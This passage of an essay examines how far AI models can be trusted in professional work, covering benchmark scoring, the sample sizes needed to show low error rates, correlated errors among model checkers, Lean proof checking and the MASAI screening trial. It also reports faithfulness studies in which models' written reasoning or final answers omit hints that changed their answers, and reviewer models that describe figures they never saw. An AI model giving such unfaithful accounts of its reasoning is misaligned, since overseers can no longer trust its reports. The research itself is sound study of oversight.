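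The test also provides little evidence about some professions. Only two of its 122 current tasks are legal, compared with 19 in health and medicine and 16 in engineering. *APEX-Agents* (2026) covers law better, with 160 tasks each from corporate lawyers, investment bankers and management consultants. In January 2026 the best model completed 24 per cent of all the tasks on a first attempt, but that result is now old.

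### Why the scores disagree

The tests use different tasks, which accounts for part of the gap. But scoring makes a large difference even when the tasks and the answers are the same:

| Test and model | Average share of marks | Tasks with full marks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP.pdf, GPT-5.5 | 76.8% | 25% | Surge AI |
| Agents' Last Exam, easiest group of tasks, Codex with GPT-5.5 | 64.7% | 38.1% | Sun and colleagues |
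| Agents' Last Exam, hardest group of tasks, Codex with GPT-5.5 | 11.2% | 0% | Sun and colleagues |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon | 77.4% | 45.9% | Snorkel AI |

Small chances of error add up over a task. Suppose a task has five criteria and a model has a 77 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet all five only 27 per cent of the time (0.77⁵ = 0.27). To meet all five 95 per cent of the time, it would need a 99 per cent chance on each.

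GDPval's preference scores compare two pieces of work and don't set a minimum standard. A model can win because the human's document was worse, even if neither was fit to use. A loss caused by an ugly slide counts the same as one caused by a wrong diagnosis. A model that won 85 per cent of its comparisons but made a dangerous error in 2 per cent of its documents would rank above one that won 60 per cent and made such an error in 0.1 per cent, but a professional who had to sign the documents would want the second model.

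The two kinds of score can move in opposite directions. Artificial Analysis runs its own variant of GDPval, which ranks models against one another instead of against people. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower on it than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that the older model would win about 56 per cent of direct comparisons. On GDP.pdf, however, the newer model met all the criteria in 31 per cent of attempts, compared with 27 per cent for the older one.

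An engineer who seals a drawing needs to know whether anything in it is seriously wrong, and neither kind of test measures exactly that. A strict test can fail an answer for a minor omission, or pass one with a serious error that nobody thought to include in the criteria. A marking list for the hall beam might cover the load factors, the bending moment and the choice of steel section but omit what the room is for.

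Results from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, show the difference between average ability and reliability. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, METR estimated this at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a wide margin of error. The model's 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes.

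Few clients would accept work that is wrong one time in five. Extending METR's logistic curve to a 99 per cent success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is too far outside the data to take literally, but it shows that we can infer little from a long 50 per cent horizon about which tasks a model will almost never get wrong.

### How many clean cases a low error rate takes

A large sample is needed to show that a model almost never makes a serious mistake. The upper limit of 3/200 on the failure rate for the engineer's rechecked drawings comes from a general rule for samples with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent, for 95 per cent confidence, gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

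To show that a model fails in fewer than 1 case in 1,000, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a single failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700. None of the tests above is large enough, even if a model got everything right:

| Clean cases | Failure rate that the result can rule out |
|---|---|
| 100 (GDP.pdf) | Above 3% |
| 122 (Agents' Last Exam v1.1) | Above 2.5% |
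| 220 (GDPval public set) | Above 1.4% |
| 1,320 (GDPval full set) | Above 0.23% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

Even a test of 500 cases with no errors would rule out only error rates above 0.6 per cent. Doctronic, a prescription-renewal company, compared its system with clinicians on 500 cases. Running a model five times on the same 100 questions doesn't produce 500 independent cases, because a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again.

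As with the test drawings, the cases must resemble those the model will meet in use, and a model needs a new test after it changes. For example, making no errors on 3,000 typed prescriptions is only weak evidence that a model will handle handwritten ones correctly.

On average, each expert review in GDPval took 109 minutes and cost $86. At those rates, reviewing 3,000 cases would take 5,450 hours, or nearly three years of one person's working time, and cost about $258,000. A large developer could easily afford that for one kind of work. Testing every kind of work a general model might do, and repeating the tests for each new version, would cost far more.

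Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only half of the serious ones, finding none in 3,000 cases rules out only failure rates above 2 in 1,000. GDPval's experts agreed 71 per cent of the time about which piece of work was better. When new experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its version in about 23 per cent of their ratings. Experts would probably agree more often about whether a beam is too weak than about which report reads better, but the results would still depend on their judgement.

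### Error rates among human professionals

Human professionals rarely have to meet this standard. No licensing board requires an engineer to produce 3,000 faultless drawings before she can use her seal, and most clients never learn how often their lawyer or auditor is wrong. It may therefore seem unfair to reject a model for lacking evidence that professionals don't have either.

Pharmacy is one of the few professions where researchers have counted errors directly. Flynn, Barker and Carnahan (2003), in *National Observational Study of Prescription Dispensing Accuracy and Safety in 50 Pharmacies*, had observers compare the medicines that US pharmacies dispensed with what prescribers had ordered. They found 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions (1.7 per cent). The researchers judged five of the errors to be clinically important, or about one in every 900 prescriptions. Accuracy at individual pharmacies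 ranged from 87 to 100 per cent.

These figures support part of the objection. The least accurate pharmacy got about one prescription in eight wrong, and its customers had no way of knowing. A model would need only about 175 error-free prescriptions to show that it made fewer errors overall than the average pharmacy. To show that it made fewer clinically important errors, it would need about 2,700 prescriptions without one. A standard of 1 in 1,000 is therefore close to what ordinary pharmacies already achieved on clinically important errors.

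The fairest test would give models and licensed professionals the same unselected cases and count the serious errors in both sets of work. To distinguish a serious error rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 with the usual statistical confidence, researchers would need about 23,500 cases from each group. GDPval, which collected human and model work on the same tasks, has 1,320.

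## Experiments with models as checkers

A model with a high error rate may still be safe to use if a second check catches most of its mistakes. Suppose a model completes 1,000 tasks and gets 50 wrong. An independent checker that misses 20 per cent of errors lets 10 through. Another independent checker with the same miss rate would cut the 10 to 2.

The result is much worse if the checker shares the author's blind spot on 25 of the 50 wrong items, perhaps because both misread the same kind of room label. The checker then passes all 25, plus 5 (20 per cent) of the other 25, so 30 wrong items get through. A second checker with the same blind spot would reduce that only to 26, and even a checker that caught every other error would leave 25.

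If a share s of errors fall in the checker's blind spot and it misses a share m of the rest, it misses s + (1 − s)m of all errors. Here that is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A more capable model should lower m but will not necessarily lower s.

### How many errors models find

The true miss rate may be higher than 20 per cent. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 research papers and asked two models to review them. The papers were submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference, written too late for either model to have seen them in training. A careful reader could detect every error from the paper itself. For example, one abstract gave a speed-up of 2.5 times, while the results still gave 2.25.

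The models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1 per cent of the errors when Alharbi asked for an ordinary review. When he also told them to cross-check numbers and claims, they found 22.2 per cent. A checker that found 22 per cent of errors would miss 39 of the 50 wrong items, even if it shared no blind spots with the author.

The models' reviews were also too favourable. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8, while the models' averages stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group. When the models received the papers' figures as well as the text, they gave higher scores but found a smaller share of the errors. When they received only the text, half of their reviews still described figures. Alharbi then had Qwen act as editor and decide which papers to accept. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6 per cent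 of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average model score of at least 6.

Both models are well behind today's best. Alharbi also did not ask human reviewers to look for the same planted errors, and people miss many errors too, so the experiment can't show that the models were worse than the reviewers they might replace.

### A fresh conversation or a different model

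One possible remedy is to have a different model review the work, or the same model in a new conversation, where it cannot see its earlier reasoning. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared these options. A model that Song's logs identify as Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work: ten short programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each. Song ran ten kinds of review three times on every piece, for a total of 900 sessions.

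In some sessions, Claude reviewed its work in the same conversation in which it had done the work. In others, it reviewed the work in a new conversation, with or without the original request. Three models from other companies also reviewed the work, with or without the request. A program compared the reports with the list of planted errors. The table gives average results, excluding failed sessions and one run whose records Song could not trust.

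| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude, second pass in the same conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude, new conversation, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Claude, new conversation, work and request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.4, work only | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.3% | 29.2% |
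| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work only | 23.9% | 34.2% |

Claude found about as many errors in a new conversation as before, and mostly the same ones. It did worse when asked to look again in the same conversation, which was the only kind of review whose overall score differed significantly from that of a new conversation with the work alone. GPT-5.4 found the most errors, but its overall score, which also counts false alarms, was not significantly higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model, did no better than Claude reviewing itself, so using a different model does not necessarily improve checking.

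Combining reviews by two different models found more errors than combining two reviews by the same model. In the first run, Claude in a fresh conversation found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7 per cent. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh conversation, together found 64, or 42.7 per cent.

Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 errors between them, and both found 35 of these (41.2 per cent). If they had found errors independently of each other, they would have had only about 24 in common (56 × 64 ÷ 150) and found about 96 between them. Some errors are harder for any reviewer to find, which would explain part of the overlap. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 85 to 87.

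The improvement may also have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. On the 29 pieces of work that Song could compare, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, and the mixed pair found 82. That difference could be due to chance.

There are other reasons to treat the 56.7 per cent with caution. Claude's fresh reviews found 56 errors in one run but only 37 and 29 in the others, and the mixed pairs found between 44.7 and 56.7 per cent of the errors across all the runs. The work was in Korean and the matching program looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have undercounted Claude's findings. Song did not check the matches by hand. When he made a similar comparison using published data from older models, the mixed pair had no clear advantage.

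Reviewers were better at finding some kinds of error than others. GPT-5.4, given the request as well as the work, found 58 per cent of factual errors but only 26 per cent of failures to allow for the conditions in which someone would use the work. Claude, in a fresh conversation, found 48 per cent of the factual errors and 13 per cent of the failures to allow for conditions of use. The beam designed for a classroom instead of an assembly hall is closer to the latter.

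Each piece contained five planted errors. GPT-5.4 typically found two and also reported about five problems that matched none of them. Some of those may have been real defects that nobody had planted, but someone would have to check each one to separate them from false alarms.

### Shared mistakes

Song's experiment used only a few models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time.

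Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Competition between developers therefore does not guarantee that a buyer can find an independent checker.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to mark the others' answers. A marker accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated weaker models. It also rejected correct answers to questions that it got wrong itself, so it underrated stronger models. If a firm used an older model to check a newer one, the checker could likewise pass mistakes that both models make and reject some of the answers that only the newer model gets right.

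A third is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Some of the agreement also comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions on which all 37 models it compared were marked wrong, and found that some of the strongest agreement arose from flaws in the test, so the models may have been right in those cases.

Faulty questions and difficulty do not seem to fully explain why models make mistakes on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one, even allowing for some items being harder. When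 all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time.

A formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In Kohli's main test, r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. People also share errors, but the human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure.

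Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors coincide more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. If two judges are each wrong 8 per cent of the time and their errors have this correlation, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60 per cent of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 = 0.595). If one did the work and the other checked it, the checker would miss about 30 of every 50 errors, as in the example with the shared blind spot.

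This result supports Bauer's premise that capable models make many of the same errors, at least when they judge written answers. The correlation could be quite different when they check beams or prescriptions.

Hossain and colleagues found far less correlation, about 0.07, between leading models and small ones that anyone can download, but the small models made many more mistakes. On the 400 pairs, a vote among eleven large and small models was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the mixed group did better, at 71.3 per cent compared with 68.0 per cent. Choosing a checker therefore means weighing accuracy against independence, and the best choice depends on the task.

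Voting can also discard a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 98.4 per cent of its legal questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. The majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. A lawyer with all 15 answers would often have the right one, but she would need to look up the law to identify it, because the majority is sometimes wrong.

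### Proof checkers and reconciliations

Deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules and give the same verdict every time, avoid the problem of shared blind spots. A type checker rejects a computer program that uses text where a number belongs. A reconciliation compares each payment in a company's accounts with the bank's records and lists any that do not match. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms or something already proved.

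None of these programs checks whether an argument sounds right, so they catch a persuasive mistake as easily as an obvious one. The same model can even write both the argument and the formal version to be checked. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, a model found the results and then translated each argument into Lean. Lean would have rejected any translation with a faulty step, regardless of the model's confidence in it.

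OpenAI's next large release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from a model given about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that only about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

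The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The company found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. It is unclear whether any of the withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, so the episode alone does not show how much formal proofs would have helped.

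When a result has no formal proof, a specialist still has to read the argument. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but thought some of the proofs without Lean versions would contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

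Another model's opinion is a poor substitute for formal checking. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* that when she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results, it called the result a serious hallucination. That answer does not establish whether the proof is worthless or the model rejected a good one. A proof that Lean accepts needs no second opinion on its steps.

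Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of checking, yet more than half of the main results in the October release lacked it. In most professional work, rules cover less of the job. If 20 of the 50 wrong items in the earlier example broke a rule that a program could test, the program would catch those 20, but the other 30 would need another check.

### Checking the right thing

A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they care about. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a Lean proof in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper,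 so readers could not rely on it as a check of the paper. Hansen thought that the Lean code probably contained a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs.

The check on the school's beam has the same weakness. A program that checks the calculation will pass the classroom beam every time. The office could add a rule that each room's use must match the architect's current drawing. The program would then catch the mistake if someone had given it the current drawing and the architect had labelled the room correctly.

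With each new rule, more of the work can be checked reliably, but someone has to decide what the rules are and whether they fit the case. In mathematics, a reader can at least compare a short formal statement with the original question. A school's needs are harder to write down, and they may change after the designer has started.

Lean also cannot be held accountable for a proof. When Scientific American covered the August results, an OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the company took responsibility for their correctness.

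### Facts outside the file

Some errors can't be found by checking the work alone. If the classroom beam's drawing, calculations and floor plan all agree, a checker can find the mistake only by asking the school. An auditor writes to the bank for the same reason, and an inspector visits a site because the builder may not have followed the drawings.

These checks are not affected by mistakes in the file. An out-of-date floor plan can mislead the designer and every model that reads it, but it does not change what the school's head teacher says by phone. A checker can therefore gain more from a new source of information than from greater intelligence. Suppose that 15 of the 25 errors in the shared blind spot came from wrong facts in the file, and that confirming those facts with clients would catch 12 of them. This would reduce the number of wrong items getting through from 30 to 18. A model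 that caught every error outside the blind spot would reduce it only to 25.

Tools let a model make some of these checks itself. With access to the web, a document store and email, it can look up a current building code, open the architect's latest drawing or write to the school. Such access should also prevent some false alarms. In Song's experiment, the reviewing models raised 136 false alarms by flagging real tools or features as nonexistent, apparently because these were missing from their training data. A web search might have prevented these errors.

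Tools help only if the model identifies which facts need confirming. Alharbi's models found nearly twice as many errors when instructed to cross-check, although they already had all the information they needed. An office can cover the predictable cases by requiring certain confirmations on every job, such as the use of each room, but it cannot list every fact that might be wrong.

The source has to be independent as well. If the school's online records still describe the hall as a classroom, checking against them repeats the mistake. If a dishonest company supplies a link to its "bank", a model that follows the link will receive whatever the company put there. An auditor avoids this by finding the bank's address herself. A model could do the same if the bank were willing to answer it.

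Physical facts are even harder for a model to check. It can examine photographs or sensor readings of a steel connection, but someone else chose what to record and what to leave out. An inspector on site can look behind a panel if something nearby seems odd. A model could direct a person or a drone to look, but the check would then depend on that person or drone.

Anyone relying on such a check also needs to know that it took place. A model's statement that it confirmed a balance is not enough, because Alharbi's models described figures they had never received. The office can instead inspect the record of messages sent and received, which is a deterministic check. That record does not establish whether a model's account of its reasoning is equally trustworthy.

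### The MASAI trial

In breast screening, researchers tested a specialised AI system in one checking role, on real patients, and judged it against what happened to them afterwards. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women, recruited in 2021 and 2022, to either this double reading or reading supported by Transpara, a program built to detect breast cancer.

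Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and the places the program had marked as suspicious. They, not the program, decided whether to call a woman back for further tests.

Screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. Nearly the same share of screened women were called back and found not to have cancer, at 1.5 per cent with AI support and 1.4 per cent without. Radiologists made 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI-supported group.

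Some of the extra cancers that a screening programme finds might never have caused harm, so finding more does not prove that it misses fewer dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. In the final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference of about 11 cancers between groups of roughly 53,000. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse. Screening with AI support detected 80.5 per cent of known cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard reading.

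The number of interval cancers reflects what the program and the radiologists missed together, including any cancer a radiologist missed because a low score was reassuring. The experiments on language models have no equivalent measure of how many faulty designs or filings reach the public after a model has checked them. They measure only how many planted errors a model finds or how often it agrees with an answer key.

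The trial's result applies to one program doing one task within a screening service that already had trained readers and a system for recording later diagnoses. It supports replacing the second radiologist with the program for most women. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test letting the program clear the low-risk ones by itself.

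## Studies of the explanations models give

A message log can prove that a model wrote to the school, but if the beam is still too weak, the licensing board will want to know why. Accountability includes a duty to explain, and a language model can always produce an explanation.

Suppose the board asks why the model allowed only 40 pounds per square foot for people and furniture when it sized a beam, and the model answers that the floor plan labelled the room as a classroom. This reason is plausible but may not be the real one. The model could have copied the size of a similar beam in the file and used the label only to answer the board. Even if the label was the cause, the board can rely on the reason only if the model would have specified a stronger beam for a plan marked "assembly hall", and would do so on the next job.

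### Planting a hint

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In the standard test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the working mentions the hint.

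Researchers at Anthropic ran this test on two models in 2025. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so detail did not indicate candour.

Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7 per cent of these. Rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. The rate was lowest (35.5 per cent) when the hint claimed that the model had chosen the suggested answer before, and highest (79.4 per cent) when the hint was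 a supposedly stolen answer key.

These figures don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, and DeepSeek-R1, which Anthropic had also tested, scored 74.8 per cent on them. The marking method also matters, since a second one put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7.

The models mentioned the hint much less often in their final answers than in their working. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the working but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its working and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In 55.4 per cent of cases the working mentioned the hint and the answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.5 per cent. A design office that keeps only a model's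 final report therefore discards the working, which is better evidence than the report.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, since a short text cannot record everything that influenced an answer. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests, and models allowed to reason at greater length mentioned hints far more often. The objection is fair as a point about method, but it helps less at a hearing. An engineer who failed to mention that she had copied the beam design from another job would have left out what the board most needed to know.

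In another test, reported in *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini planted errors in the written reasoning of eleven Anthropic and OpenAI models, then asked for the answer that followed from the altered steps and for a fresh answer. The models' answers depended on the written steps in 56.1 per cent of trials overall and in 67 to 69 per cent for the newest models, though the test used only 30 problems. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a small medical study in which only about a tenth of the reasoning steps individually affected the answer.

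Anthropic reports that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, reflects its later behaviour well. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and it does not show whether the reasoning includes what led to that behaviour. Written reasoning can match what a model goes on to do while omitting why it took that course.

### Whether a reason binds the model

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether supplying a fact that a model had listed as missing would change its decision. Small models answered questions by choosing among candidates, such as films. They then named a candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. One model's stated reason for ruling out a film was that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, the model switched to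 that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length made no difference.

The results were mixed. In one set of trials, the odds favoured the missing fact over the irrelevant sentence by about 3.6 to 1. Rastogi found no clear effect like this with a second group of models, or when the first group had six options instead of four. About a third of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the fact the model called missing.

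Larger models may do better, but medical studies suggest that the problem extends beyond film trivia. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found that models reasoned inconsistently about clinically similar cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 medical exam questions and found that even when answers were consistent, the reasoning could have been constructed after the fact. A regulator who sees a model give the same answer ten times therefore cannot assume that it is following the rule in its explanation.

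### Whether explanations help reviewers

An unfaithful explanation could still be useful if it helped a reviewer catch mistakes. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the public to check AI-generated answers about science articles. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw an explanation written by a model. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's acceptance and accuracy rates, so they are approximate.

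| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

People who read explanations missed most of the wrong answers but rejected few right ones, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Missing a wrong answer matters more to someone sealing a drawing than rejecting a right one. The model had instructions to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. This makes the test severe, though a model explaining its own mistake does much the same thing. Professionals might also be more sceptical than these participants.

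Explanations can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. When they also read an explanation, their accuracy was 48.8 per cent, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that when explanations were written to persuade, people relied more on both right and wrong predictions and were no more accurate on average.

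Cohen and colleagues got a better result with logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI answered 60 per cent of them correctly. People who saw only its answers corrected 27.5 per cent of its mistakes, while those who also read its explanations corrected 47.5 per cent, still less than half. People who read the explanations answered 72.5 per cent of the questions correctly, more than the AI alone.

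More accurate models do not necessarily give more helpful explanations. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well explanations from seven models helped three other models, used as raters, tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations from the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest. In a separate test, 19 students judged mathematical answers and were right 83.6 per cent of the time without the working and 80.9 per cent with it. Adding the results of an outside fact-check to the explanations helped, but rewording them did not.

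### Explanations that are cheaper to check than the answer

Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that an explanation helps people decide only if it lets them verify the answer, and that it matters little whether the explanation describes the AI's real reasoning. Fok's table covers 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed that explanations had this effect. However, Fok decided which explanations allowed verification, and classed those for logic questions as not allowing it, which fits poorly with Cohen's later result.

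The effort of checking an answer and the reward for getting it right explain much of the pattern. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers on hard mazes, where checking a proposed route took much less effort than finding one, but not on easy mazes. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money.

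A quoted clause with its page number passes this test. In the insurance claim from the driver who lived in a recreational vehicle, if a model answers that the policy excludes the accident and quotes the exclusion, a claims handler can read it on the page without searching the whole policy. But another clause could still override the one quoted, and a model that missed the exclusion could have quoted the main clause just as accurately. The quotation also helps only if the handler checks it, and *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people in earlier studies inspected the sources behind an AI's answer.

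Clinical judgements usually fail the test. Suppose a model advises against giving more fluid to a patient with sepsis and cites the patient's blood pressure, blood tests and heart function. The doctor can confirm each figure in the chart. But to know whether the model has weighed them correctly, she has to assess the patient herself, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Fok's table includes an experiment on sepsis treatment in which explanations did not help.

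The engineer can easily check the claim about the classroom by phoning the school. The claim would be most useful if it appeared on the drawing itself, before anyone ordered steel. It would help even if the label hadn't led the model to that beam, because a wrong assumption about the room is still worth finding.

### People also misreport their reasons

Human professionals do not have full access to their own reasons either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

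Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, showed people the face they had rejected, and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some of these reasons referred to features of the face they had rejected.

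It would therefore be unreasonable to reject a model merely because it sometimes gives a false account of itself. But tribunals do not depend on the professional's account alone. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), an English judge recommended that courts in commercial cases rely on documents and place little weight on witnesses' memories of conversations, although the Court of Appeal later denied that this was a general rule. A licensing board can read the calculations and emails the engineer wrote at the time, let a lawyer question her about contradictions, and hear from her colleagues and the client.

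### Logs and reruns

Logs can be as good as the records made at the time, and may be better than most engineers' files. A design office can save every document the model opened, every message it sent and every version of the drawing. It should also save the working, given how much more often the working mentions a hint, but some commercial developers show customers only a summary of it. A log can show that the model received the outdated floor plan, but not that the plan caused the error. Whoever holds the log may also have a reason to alter it.

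Cross-examination is harder to reproduce with a model. In a new conversation, the model has no memory of the job beyond what the investigator gives it, so its answer is a fresh interpretation of the file. An investigator can learn more by rerunning the job with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human engineer. Suppose the model chooses the weak beam in 92 of 100 runs with the classroom label, but in only 4 of 100 when the label reads "assembly hall". The label clearly affects the choice. If the second figure were 90, an explanation that relied on the label would be wrong, however sensible it sounded.

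Rastogi's models repeated their original choice in all 1,264 reruns without edits, but he had switched off the randomness in their output. Commercial models often vary between runs, so the investigator needs many reruns. The office must also have kept the instructions, files and search results, and the developer must still offer the same version of the model. Even a successful rerun shows only what caused the choice, so an expert still has to judge whether a reasonable engineer would have trusted the label.

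Evidence from other sources remains useful when a model has done the work. The school can produce its own emails, and the architect can show when the plan changed. A second model's reading of the log is weaker evidence. When Saffarini asked models whether altered reasoning contained an error, they detected the error only 4.1 per cent of the time, even with a hint. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that plausible explanations made most of the models it tested as judges more likely to accept an answer.

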